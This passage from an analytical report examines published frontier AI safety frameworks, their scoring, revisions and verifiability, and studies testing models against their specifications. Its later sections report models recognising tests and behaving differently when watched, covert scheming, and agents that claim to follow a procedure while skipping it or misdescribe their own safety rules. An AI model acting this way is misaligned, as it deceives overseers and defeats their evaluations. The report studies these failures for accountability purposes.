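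Repeat checks could still catch some dishonesty. An auditor could be required to save every prompt so that a second team could rerun them on the same version of the model. Answers vary by chance, but if the true failure rate were 5%, two honest runs of 1,000 prompts would rarely differ by more than about two percentage points. A larger gap would suggest that somebody had invented or altered results, which was the main fault in Gujarat. The second team could also check plain facts, such as whether a filter was running on a given route. But rerunning the prompts would not show whether the auditor had chosen the right ones.

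## What the published frameworks commit firms to

When Illinois's audits begin, they can find a firm in breach only of what its own framework promises. A firm that promises "appropriate" safeguards probably can't be found in breach, unlike one that promises to filter requests on every route. Several groups have studied the published frameworks closely and shown which kind of promise firms make.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

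The most detailed reading is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. It scores the twelve frameworks that companies had published after pledging to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The 65 criteria are based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and include whether the firm states the most risk it is willing to accept and how often it will test its models.

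A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 10% for a bare mention, 50% for a decent account with important gaps and 100% for an exemplary one. Commitments worded with "may" score lower than those worded with "will". Two researchers split the initial scoring by criterion, and two more checked the results for consistency. The team published its quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so anyone can dispute them. The criteria fall into four groups, and a firm's overall score is the average of its four group scores.

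| Group of criteria | Median | Highest-scoring firm | Best clauses combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 51% |

The last column scores a hypothetical framework that combines the best-scoring firm's text for each criterion. The gap between this framework and the median is widest in governance. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a formal risk committee. Anthropic has an executive in charge of carrying out its policy, and a committee of OpenAI's board can review management's decisions. No firm has all three, although banks and nuclear operators have long had similar arrangements. Stelling and colleagues suggest that firms could adopt these arrangements now, but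 that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. That would explain why even the combined framework scores only 28% on risk analysis.

However, that 28% looks too low. OpenAI's framework alone scores 28% in the group, even though it gets only 10% for describing how secure a model must be at each level of capability, where G42's gets 90%. A framework that combined G42's clause with the rest of OpenAI's text would score more than 28%. The methods may well be immature, since no firm states what probability of severe harm it would accept. But more of the shortfall could be due to firms' choices than the published figures suggest.

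The ranking also depends on the weights. If governance did not count, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 29%, and G42 would fall from third place to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. The ranking is weak evidence of which firm is safer, because the criteria measure whether a firm describes a process, not how good the process is. Amazon has the best score for security measures, 74%, with nearly three pages of details such as its encryption standards. xAI, which wrote that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", scores 0%. Its security could be as good as Amazon's, but its framework doesn't give enough detail to tell.

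The findings about what every firm omits are more reliable because they hold under any weighting. No firm sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed. None promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The median score for safeguards against a model escaping human control is 6%, and firms mostly describe planned research in this area.

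### Promises that weakened on revision

xAI was one of two companies that revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. Its February 2025 draft committed it to having outsiders test its safeguards by attacking them. The August version drops this commitment and says only that xAI "may" give vetted outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. The draft also committed xAI to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but the August version says only that it "may" do so.

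Google DeepMind's earlier framework set a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, giving "2x" the pace of 2020 to 2024 as an example. The newer framework refers to "historical rates" and gives no number. It also replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and it lets the company weigh a model's risk against that of competitors' models when deciding whether to release it.

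A firm may have good reasons for such changes, such as finding that a threshold measured the wrong thing, or it may have tightened its practice while shortening its text. But neither firm explained its changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was applying what it had learned or weakening its commitments. Both revisions came before SB 53's duty to justify material changes took effect. Version 3 of Anthropic's framework, from February 2026, dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. This was a larger retreat than either of the other revisions, but Anthropic published its reasons at length.

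Seven experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) strongly criticized these retreats. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, from benchmark results to the treatment of whistleblowers, with evidence up to June 2026. Each expert gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. No company got more than a C+ overall. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese developer Z.ai have not published frameworks but each got a D-, partly because they have safety teams.

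The index puts Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, as Stelling and colleagues do, but this is weak confirmation because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for this part. The institute also exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. That indicator counts towards the information-sharing grade, not the frameworks grade. The panel's sympathies could still make all the grades harsher, though they would probably affect the order of the companies less.

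### Templates and copied wording

Frameworks resemble one another partly because their writers start from the same texts. METR, a research nonprofit that tests frontier models, proposed this kind of policy in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine elements that recur across twelve frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, nine have capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development.

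Counting the elements in the frameworks makes them look better than scoring them does. All twelve have accountability provisions, yet the median governance score is 20%. Eight have conditions for halting development, but Stelling and colleagues gave no firm more than 50% for its commitment to stop. Counting is still useful for finding elements a firm has left out.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written for an imaginary company, and any firm may copy it. It draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, with some material from SB 53 and METR's own survey. A key shows which passages come from which law. Some sections are ready to use, such as the one on cyberattacks, which has two tiers. The lower tier applies to a model that can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A firm that makes such a model available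 must check the identity of anyone who wants its advanced hacking abilities, monitor for criminal use and filter harmful outputs. The higher tier raises the threshold to forty hours and adds sealed test environments for internal use.

METR's example leaves blanks in other sections. A firm must supply its own justification for when it tests its models, and the August 2025 version had an ellipsis in place of the tier for harmful manipulation. METR says in a disclaimer that it does not believe the example "reduces risks to acceptable levels", and that it does not recommend the example except as a response to regulation.

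Some wording now passes between laws, templates and firms' frameworks. OpenAI's governance framework and METR's example both define cyber risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Both also let a firm skip a scheduled update if it will release a more capable model within a month. Both probably took these passages from the Code, so the overlap does not show that OpenAI used METR's draft. The Code and SB 53 in turn drew heavily on the firms' early voluntary policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes those policies as a foundation for regulation around the world. Firms' policies thus helped shape the rules that now shape their frameworks, much as Edelman found in employment law.

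Shared headings make frameworks easier to compare and missing answers easier to spot. A regulator would learn most about a firm from what it puts in METR's blanks, and almost nothing from shared sentences, since they would fit any firm. Copied sentences can still be binding, however. METR's example includes light tests each time the effective computing power used in training doubles, and if a large developer copied this into its Californian framework, state law would require it to run those tests. Copying a vague sentence commits a firm to less.

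### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has one framework for its own purposes and another for regulators. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, as its framework under SB 53, and the document also serves as the public summary of the framework required by the EU Code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older document "the foundation" of its approach. California could penalize OpenAI for breaching the newer document rather than the older one, although SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might cover both.

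| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
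| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3, but none for manipulation |
| What a level triggers | High: set types of safeguard. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Nothing specific to the tier |
| What OpenAI will publish | Capability evaluations for each main risk, for major releases | "Details" of its assessments |

The governance framework is the stricter of the two in some respects. It covers more risks and sets a much lower bar for severe harm. It also lacks the older document's clause on competitors, under which OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. (OpenAI would have to say so publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.)

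The newer document makes weaker commitments about what OpenAI will do after a dangerous result. OpenAI took much of the wording of its tiers from the older thresholds. Tier 3 for weapons, like the old Critical level, covers a model that can help an expert create a highly dangerous new biological agent. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must stop developing a model that reaches that level until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, points out that the framework does not yet specify those safeguards, but the requirement to stop is definite. Under the governance framework, OpenAI "implements appropriate safety mitigations" whatever the tier. It won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it decides both how much risk remains and how much is acceptable.

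The governance framework does not tie set safeguards to each tier. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced the High and Critical levels as thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments". The compliance document largely keeps the thresholds but omits the commitments. An earlier beta version of the Preparedness Framework was more explicit, allowing OpenAI to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place.

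OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except where they concern AI self-improvement. The exception is puzzling, because none of the three tiers contains a threshold for self-improvement. The older document sets a numerical one, which a model meets if it helps to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, arguing that monitoring after release is a better defence than testing beforehand. That may be right, but the EU Code calls for measurable tiers for every systemic risk a firm identifies. OpenAI may have included tiers for manipulation in the full version it gives to the AI Office.

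The 20-page governance framework uses the word "appropriate" more than a dozen times, applying it to safeguards, safety margins, the use of outside advice and the response to incidents. OpenAI also reserves the right to use "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a tier, a phrase it carried over from the Preparedness Framework. There is a decent case for using judgement, because a test may be badly designed, or a model may do better with tools that the testers did not have. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. A mechanical rule would also encourage tuning to the test, as Wijen's argument predicts. But an outsider who disagreed with a holistic judgement would have no stated rule to use to show that it was wrong.

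OpenAI's newer governance framework also gives less attention to internal use than its Preparedness Framework does. The governance framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", the risk of a model getting round oversight inside the company. The Preparedness Framework covers any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff use it. If a model reaches the High level for cyberattacks, that framework also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, so a state lawyer could perhaps argue that the older commitments count under SB 53. That argument is harder to make because OpenAI chose to write a separate document for SB 53.

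The governance framework also does not commit OpenAI to publishing the tier that each model reaches, which matters for the later dispute over missing tier ratings. OpenAI will record its assessments in a report and publish "details" in system cards or elsewhere, but a system card could include many details without a rating. SB 53 separately requires a summary of the assessment results, so the law may require more here than the framework does.

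### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic separated its legal duties from its voluntary policy several months before OpenAI did. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and includes capability tiers, protection for model weights and an incident plan. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

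Anthropic also argued that SB 53 would stop firms from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as models became more capable or competition grew. Less than two months after the act took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. It did so publicly, so the removal does not contradict the argument as worded. But the opening line of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the policy as a "voluntary framework", and the company had named a different document as its framework under the act. A firm with two such documents can put its strongest promises in the voluntary one, which it can change without having to justify the change to California.

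Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen's argument about aspirations supports the split, since two documents let a firm aim high in one and promise what it is sure of in the other. But the split makes the scoring studies harder to interpret. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's voluntary policy, which they judged more comprehensive than its compliance framework, and the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that predates its governance framework. Their scores for the two leading firms therefore apply to documents that neither firm has designated as its framework under SB 53.

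### Clauses that an outsider could find broken

A clause can be legally binding even if outsiders have no way to check whether the firm follows it. Three of the six clauses below come from OpenAI's governance framework, and one each comes from its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's policy and xAI's framework. The schedule for Anthropic's reports comes from a news article, *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*.

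| Clause | Could an outsider find it broken? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI will publish material changes to its governance framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Yes, by comparing saved copies of the document |
| Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months | Yes, with a calendar |
| OpenAI will publish capability evaluations for each main risk in major releases | Mostly, though it may redact or summarise them |
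| OpenAI runs models in sandboxes with "restricted egress by default" | No, unless a failure becomes public |
| OpenAI "implements appropriate safety mitigations" | No, because hardly any fact would contradict it |
| xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | No, because doing nothing is also consistent with it |

The sandbox clause is the most informative of the last three. "Egress" means outgoing network traffic, so the clause makes a factual claim about OpenAI's computers that an auditor with access to the network settings could check, allowing for whatever exceptions "by default" covers. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level is also definite, but only people inside the company would know that a model had reached that level. Access would help much less in checking the "appropriate" clause, and no amount of access would help with xAI's.

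All three clauses that an outsider can check are promises to publish further compliance documents, so a firm could honour each of them without changing what any model does. But a framework can also include clauses about model behaviour that outsiders can check. METR's example has a clause requiring users to prove their identity before a model will give them advanced help with hacking. A journalist could test that in an afternoon by opening an account without identification and asking for such help. Firms have good reason to keep the workings of their filters secret from attackers, but publishing a rule about who gets access does little to weaken it.

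### Candid firms and fluent ones

Firms can score well by writing well about safety, which is only loosely related to being safe. Google DeepMind got 10% on one criterion partly because it called its misalignment thresholds exploratory and declined to set limits of acceptable risk for them. It would probably have scored higher if it had made up a limit that it could not measure. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leaders in capability scored highest. Smaller companies may have useful lessons to teach, but Stelling and colleagues note that they may also find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out.

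Anthropic's latest revision is hard to judge by this method. Stelling and colleagues gave the old policy 50% for its commitment to stop if safeguards fell short, which was the joint highest score. The new policy drops the promise to pause even if rivals don't, so it would presumably score lower on that criterion. But if Anthropic would never have paused while its rivals carried on, the new policy describes the company more accurately than the old one. GovAI takes this view, and would rather firms be honest about their constraints than make commitments they won't follow.

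Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate a firm that does more than it discloses and overrate one that breaks its commitments. They reply that a framework exists to let outsiders hold the firm to account, so a firm that leaves out its good practices still fails at that purpose. This is a fair answer about accountability, but it doesn't settle the question of safety. GovAI's worry about candour is that other firms will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

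## Tests that compare documents with system behaviour

A close reading of a framework can show how much a firm has promised, but finding out how its model behaves requires running the model. Frontier AI frameworks are hard to test this way because most of their clauses concern what the firm will do. Researchers have instead tested model specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's Constitution from Anthropic, which set out how a firm's models should respond to users. In Europe these are also compliance documents, because the Code of Practice requires signatories to submit their specifications to the AI Office, as Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*.

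### Turning a rule into a score

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind in *SpecEval* (2025). They took 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's constitution and 23 rules that Google DeepMind wrote for an earlier chatbot, Sparrow, and turned each into 20 test prompts. For example, one OpenAI rule is that models should be "rationally optimistic". GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, generated situations where the rule applies, such as a student wanting encouragement after failing an exam, and then wrote messages the student might send. The model under test answered them. A judge model then used the rule and examples of good and bad answers to decide whether each answer complied, passing those that encouraged the student and failing those that guaranteed success.

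Ahmed and colleagues argue that a firm's model should at least satisfy the firm's own rules when another copy of the model is the judge. On this test, Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%, and averaging over judges from all three firms changed the scores little. Google's score deserves the least weight because, as Chan points out, the Sparrow rules may no longer apply to its models. The scores don't estimate how often users encounter a violation, because the researchers chose prompts that would draw a mix of good and bad answers, and a different mix would have given a different average.

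OpenAI published its own test in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering 225 clauses, each with a short note on what counts as compliance. In one prompt, a developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku and nothing else, and a user asks for three. Only an answer with one haiku complies. GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer five times on a seven-point scale, and an answer passed if its median grade was at least 6. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. The highest-scoring model was also the grader, which may have raised its score, although people had checked the grading notes against their own verdicts. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they are not weighted by how important each situation is or how often it arises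 in real use. The prompts are also simple, everyday requests.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, set a harder test in November. They wrote four prompts for each rule: a plain request, the same request inside a scenario, a borderline case and a request that pressed the model to break the rule. A model from Anthropic judged the answers. Comparing their results for GPT-4o with OpenAI's shows how much the results depend on the counting method.

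| Measure of GPT-4o's compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | Result |
|---|---|
| Guo and Wolfe: everyday prompts answered compliantly | 72% |
| Rhodes and Singer: average over all tested rules, with strict rules counting for more | 67% |
| Rhodes and Singer: prompts on strict rules answered without a violation | 64% |
| Rhodes and Singer: strict rules never broken on any prompt | 29% |

The last two rows describe the same answers. A model can handle most prompts correctly and still break most rules at least once, so OpenAI could truthfully publish the first result and a critic could truthfully publish the second. The number of rules broken at least once is the better guide for rules that should never be broken, while the share of prompts handled correctly is the better guide for rules about tone.

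The GPT-4o snapshot that Rhodes and Singer tested is also sixteen months older than the edition of the Model Spec they used. They therefore gave half the prompts to GPT-5.5, which is newer than that edition. It broke strict rules on 32% of them, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o, so OpenAI's training had evidently improved compliance. Two Anthropic models, to which OpenAI's rules don't apply, still broke them less often, at 22 to 23%. All these violation rates are probably somewhat too high, because the software that extracted the rules tended to drop their qualifications.

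### Faults in the rules and the judges

A low score can also result from a flaw in the document. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and to disclaim expertise. In SpecEval, several models explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, and the judges marked these answers as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues observe that the answers served the rule's purpose but broke its wording. If a firm trained its next model to raise this score, the model might become less useful in such emergencies.

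Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such faults on a large scale. They paired values that a good assistant should respect and had models write more than 300,000 requests that set one value against the other. In one request, a manager asks for a paragraph, without caveats, assuring the board that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Three judge models then checked a sample of the answers from five OpenAI models against the full Model Spec.

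The judges faulted all five OpenAI models on 9.7% of requests where the models' answers differed most, compared with 0.7% where their answers were similar. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five models try different approaches and every one fails, there may be no compliant answer. Some of their cases support this. The Model Spec tells models to assume that users mean well and also to avoid helping with serious harm. When a request has both a legitimate research use and a dangerous one, refusing breaks the first rule and helping breaks the second. No model can score 100% on a set of such requests, however well its maker trains it. The inference is weaker in other cases, because five models from one company may share a fault.

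The judges often disagreed too. Claude Sonnet 4 faulted 48% of answers, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each faulted about 36%. Two judges agreed on an answer about 72% of the time on average, but they would have agreed 52% of the time if they had faulted answers at random at those rates. Kappa, the usual statistic for agreement, is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement. Here it is (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.42, which statisticians call moderate. In one disputed case, a parent had asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied an accurate course that omitted both. One judge found no falsehood in it, while another considered the omission itself a breach of factual accuracy. People would probably disagree about this case too.

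Rhodes and Singer had models from Google and OpenAI judge the stored answers again. One model's overall score varied by as much as 22 percentage points depending on the judge, but the ranking of the models barely changed. Such tests are therefore much better for comparing models than for deciding whether one meets a fixed standard such as 95%. Publishing the scores could also weaken the rules. Chan warns that pressure to show adherence may lead firms to write vaguer rules or omit those that are hard to follow.

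### Rules that the tests miss

These studies provide the least evidence about the dangers that California's SB 53 and the EU Code address. Rhodes and Singer left out 88 rules, all but one from the two companies' specifications, because testing them would have meant asking for content that the model providers prohibit. Zhang and colleagues have few scenarios about biological and chemical weapons because the models they used to write requests often refused to write those. OpenAI's public test set has no adversarial prompts. A high adherence score is therefore mainly evidence about ordinary conduct. Firms and government institutes do test safeguards against catastrophic misuse, but they have good reasons not to publish the prompts.

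Most legal rules can't be turned into test prompts. Rhodes and Singer also extracted obligations from financial regulations and AI transparency laws, and used three models to assess whether an AI system could comply with or break each one in a single response. About 68% of the obligations in the companies' specifications met this criterion, compared with 32% of those in the transparency laws and 25% of those in the financial rules. Laws mostly bind firms, and one response usually can't show whether a firm has complied. For example, the AI Act requires a provider to design its system so that people know they are dealing with AI. A chatbot correctly identifying itself as AI in one response doesn't show that the provider has done so.

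In *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026), the Aithos Foundation placed 16 models in simulated businesses and gave them tasks that their makers' usage policies arguably forbid, such as phoning a dentist's receptionist while hiding that the caller is an AI. Claude Opus 4.8 did something forbidden in 2% of runs and Grok 4.3 in 79%, and nine of the models did so in most runs. The business had told the model to do the forbidden thing, so the results don't show models misbehaving on their own initiative. The foundation also relied on judge models' verdicts without having a human check them.

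Most usage policies restrict what customers may do but make no promise about the model. A violation in this test therefore shows that little in the model enforces the firm's prohibition, not that the firm has broken a commitment. The prohibition may be legally sound, but it does not help the receptionist.

### Documents for systems that do not exist

If testing behaviour is this difficult, officials may prefer to assess a firm's technical documentation. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) unintentionally showed a weakness in that approach with *AIReg-Bench*, a benchmark of how well language models judge compliance with the EU AI Act. Because real documentation is confidential and experts are expensive, they had a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini, write the documents.

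The model first invented AI systems for eight uses that the Act treats as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and emergency dispatch. It then wrote compliance profiles, each setting out whether and how a system should breach one article of the Act, and an excerpt of technical documentation to fit each profile. The researchers steered a third of the 120 excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

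Three people with legal training, from a team of six, read each excerpt. They rated how likely a large European company would be to give such a document to its assessor, and the median rating was 4 out of 5. They also rated compliance, and gave the top mark in 111 of 360 ratings. Excerpts steered towards compliance received a similar number of ratings, 120, but the totals don't show whether the top marks went to those excerpts.

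None of these systems existed, so a convincing account of risk management or human oversight is no evidence that either took place. A firm could always pay someone to write such an account, but a model can now do it in seconds and adjust the text to any article of the law. An assessor who reads only documents therefore loses the little assurance that the effort of writing them once gave. The study doesn't show that firms use models to write false accounts. Its excerpts were short, each covered one article, and the raters had no genuine documents to compare them with. A full file with dated logs and test data would be harder to invent consistently.

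The expert readers also disagreed about what counted as compliance. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and one credit-scoring excerpt received marks of 1, 5 and 5. Language models came close to the experts' median marks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point on 113 of the 120 excerpts. A weaker model, o3-mini, was more lenient than the experts on 54% of the excerpts. A regulator could use a good model to sort filings, but the model would still be assessing text, quite possibly written by another model.

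### Automatic checks on two running systems

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns requirements of the EU AI Act into 43 pass-or-fail tests that run when a company updates its software and while the system is in use. Paul and Nandy tried the tests on two deployed systems, an advisory chatbot that answered 12,000 queries a day and a generator of marketing text. They found eight failures in the chatbot and four in the generator, none of which had been flagged in the companies' existing documents.

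The chatbot's worst problem was an out-of-date fact sheet. The chatbot drew its answers from a collection of 84,000 documents, which the company rebuilt every week. Over six weeks its rate of invented answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, but nobody updated the fact sheet or reassessed the risk. The fact sheet may well have been accurate when somebody wrote it, so this decoupling happened without anyone deciding on it. Comparing the current collection with the assessed one catches the change at the first rebuild. In the other system, a safety filter stopped 99.2% of openly harmful text but let through 34% of claims that were technically true but misleading.

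Paul and Nandy tested their own tool on two systems that they don't name, and counted as a failure anything that fell short of their own reading of the law. They compared the tool with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers. For the chatbot, the manual audit took 72 hours and the tool took 18 hours, and both found the same eight problems. But they don't say that the manual auditors were independent of them, and the perfect match on both systems is a reason for someone else to repeat the comparison. As they concede, the comparison with documents is less telling than it sounds, because fact sheets are meant to describe a system, not test it.

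One of the eight failures also shows how much a numerical check depends on the choice of definition. Staff reviewed 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, which the tool flagged as far too few to detect a 5% fall in quality with 95% confidence. A 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad requires 59 reviews (1 − 0.95^59 is just over 0.95), only nine more than the staff did. Estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points requires about 385. The law requires only effective oversight. Paul and Nandy's best idea is that a firm should record each such choice with its reasons, so that an assessor can dispute it.

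An automatic check is also only as good as the information it receives. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that this information must be complete, current and verifiable, and they consider verification without direct access to the system an unsolved problem. If the invented firm's list of routes omitted its internal agents, every check could still pass.

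### Agreeing to a procedure and skipping it

Asking the model is no substitute for checking the system. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, had four models describe their own safety rules and then sent them requests that tested the descriptions. Behaviour matched the stated rule in 25% of cases for Llama 3.3 and 80% for o4-mini, although o4-mini gave no testable rule for 13 of the 45 kinds of harm. The most common failure was a model that had claimed to refuse every request of some kind and then helped. (Mittal describes the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, as external to the models under test, but it was one of the four.)

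Models can be equally unreliable about procedures. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) instructed models to open 50 files one at a time but gave them a tool that could read many files at once. The activity log recorded every tool use, so Shin could compare what a model had agreed to do with what it did. Under the default prompt, six models from five companies followed the procedure in none of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions but read files in bulk every time.

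The whole study covers 2,031 sessions in thirteen experiments, and the rate varied greatly with the task. When told to, models recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions, but masked personal data before analysing it in only 4%. Shin's explanation is that training rewards the text of an answer and not the steps behind it. Giving reasons improves the text, but masking data is a step that readers of the answer wouldn't notice.

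Shin calls the gap "structurally inevitable", but the study's results contradict this. The headline figure of zero came from a mild prompt with a convenient shortcut available. When the prompt said "do NOT batch read", three of the six models complied in at least 93% of sessions and a fourth in 90%, although GPT-4o still never did. A single correction produced compliance in all 30 sessions where Shin tried one. The mathematical argument shows that rewarding text alone leaves the procedure undetermined, but not that models must skip it.

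Shin designed the tasks, the scoring and the theory alone. There are only five kinds of task, mostly in artificial file sets, and the models are now old. The practical lesson still holds, because it comes from comparing logs with what the models wrote. Nine volunteers who read only the models' text failed, by majority vote, to recognise any of 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Guessing among three possible answers would have got about five right, so the volunteers seem to have shared a mistaken idea of what compliance looks like. If a firm reports that an AI agent reviewed every safety log individually, the agent's own statement is weak evidence, and the record of which files it opened is much stronger.

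### Models that recognise a test

A language model can often infer from the wording of a prompt that it is being tested, much as Volkswagen's software inferred a test from the movements of the car. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) discusses work in which Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs that it recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a standard programming benchmark and 16% of a test for destructive behaviour. The figure was under 1% in real conversations whose users had agreed to the research. Recognising a test can also change a model's behaviour. When OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test, the model covertly misbehaved more often.

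Vishwarupe and colleagues define the Evaluation Differential as P_T − P_D, where P_T is the rate of some behaviour in tests and P_D is the rate in ordinary use. In their example, a firm states that its model schemes (covertly works against its instructions) in at most 10% of cases. If tests find a rate of 5% and the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 + 20 = 25%, and the firm's statement is false even though its test report is accurate. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the gap, since they all measure P_T.

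A gap that large would require much more recognition than Anthropic measured. Suppose a model never fails a test it recognises, and fails the others as often as it fails in use. If it recognises a share r of the tests, its failure rate in tests is P_T = (1 − r)P_D, where P_D is its failure rate in use. With r at 0.26, the share Anthropic measured, a 5% failure rate in tests means about 6.8% in use. For 25% to look like 5%, the model would have to recognise 80% of the tests. This is somewhat reassuring, but the calculation assumes that the model is no more likely to recognise the tests it would otherwise fail. The elaborate scenarios used to test for sabotage may be both the easiest to recognise and the most important.

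System cards may also understate r. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that system cards typically count a test as recognised only if the model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, which misses silent recognition. The effect of recognition on behaviour varies between models in size and direction, so readers can't correct a published figure with a standard adjustment.

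When a model can recognise that it is being tested, reassuring results become less reliable than alarming ones, because a model that fails a test has at least shown that it can fail. But the failure rate in such a test can overstate how often the model fails in normal use. Anthropic advises caution about the frequencies in its own audits because its researchers deliberately search for failures and tailor the scenarios to the models they examine.

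## What happened when models reached written thresholds

When tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, or staff cannot rule out that it has, the firm can build the safeguards its own rule requires, hold the model back until they are ready, or change the rule. Anthropic and OpenAI have between them done all three since May 2025. It is fairly easy to find out what each firm did, but much harder to tell whether it would have done the same without a framework.

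### Claude Opus 4 and Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 the company deployed all its models under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and guarding the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 required defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic explained that a model needed ASL-3 if it had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" one.

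The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for people with only basic technical training. In one of Anthropic's trials, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. The company concluded only that it could not yet rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. On 22 May Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2.

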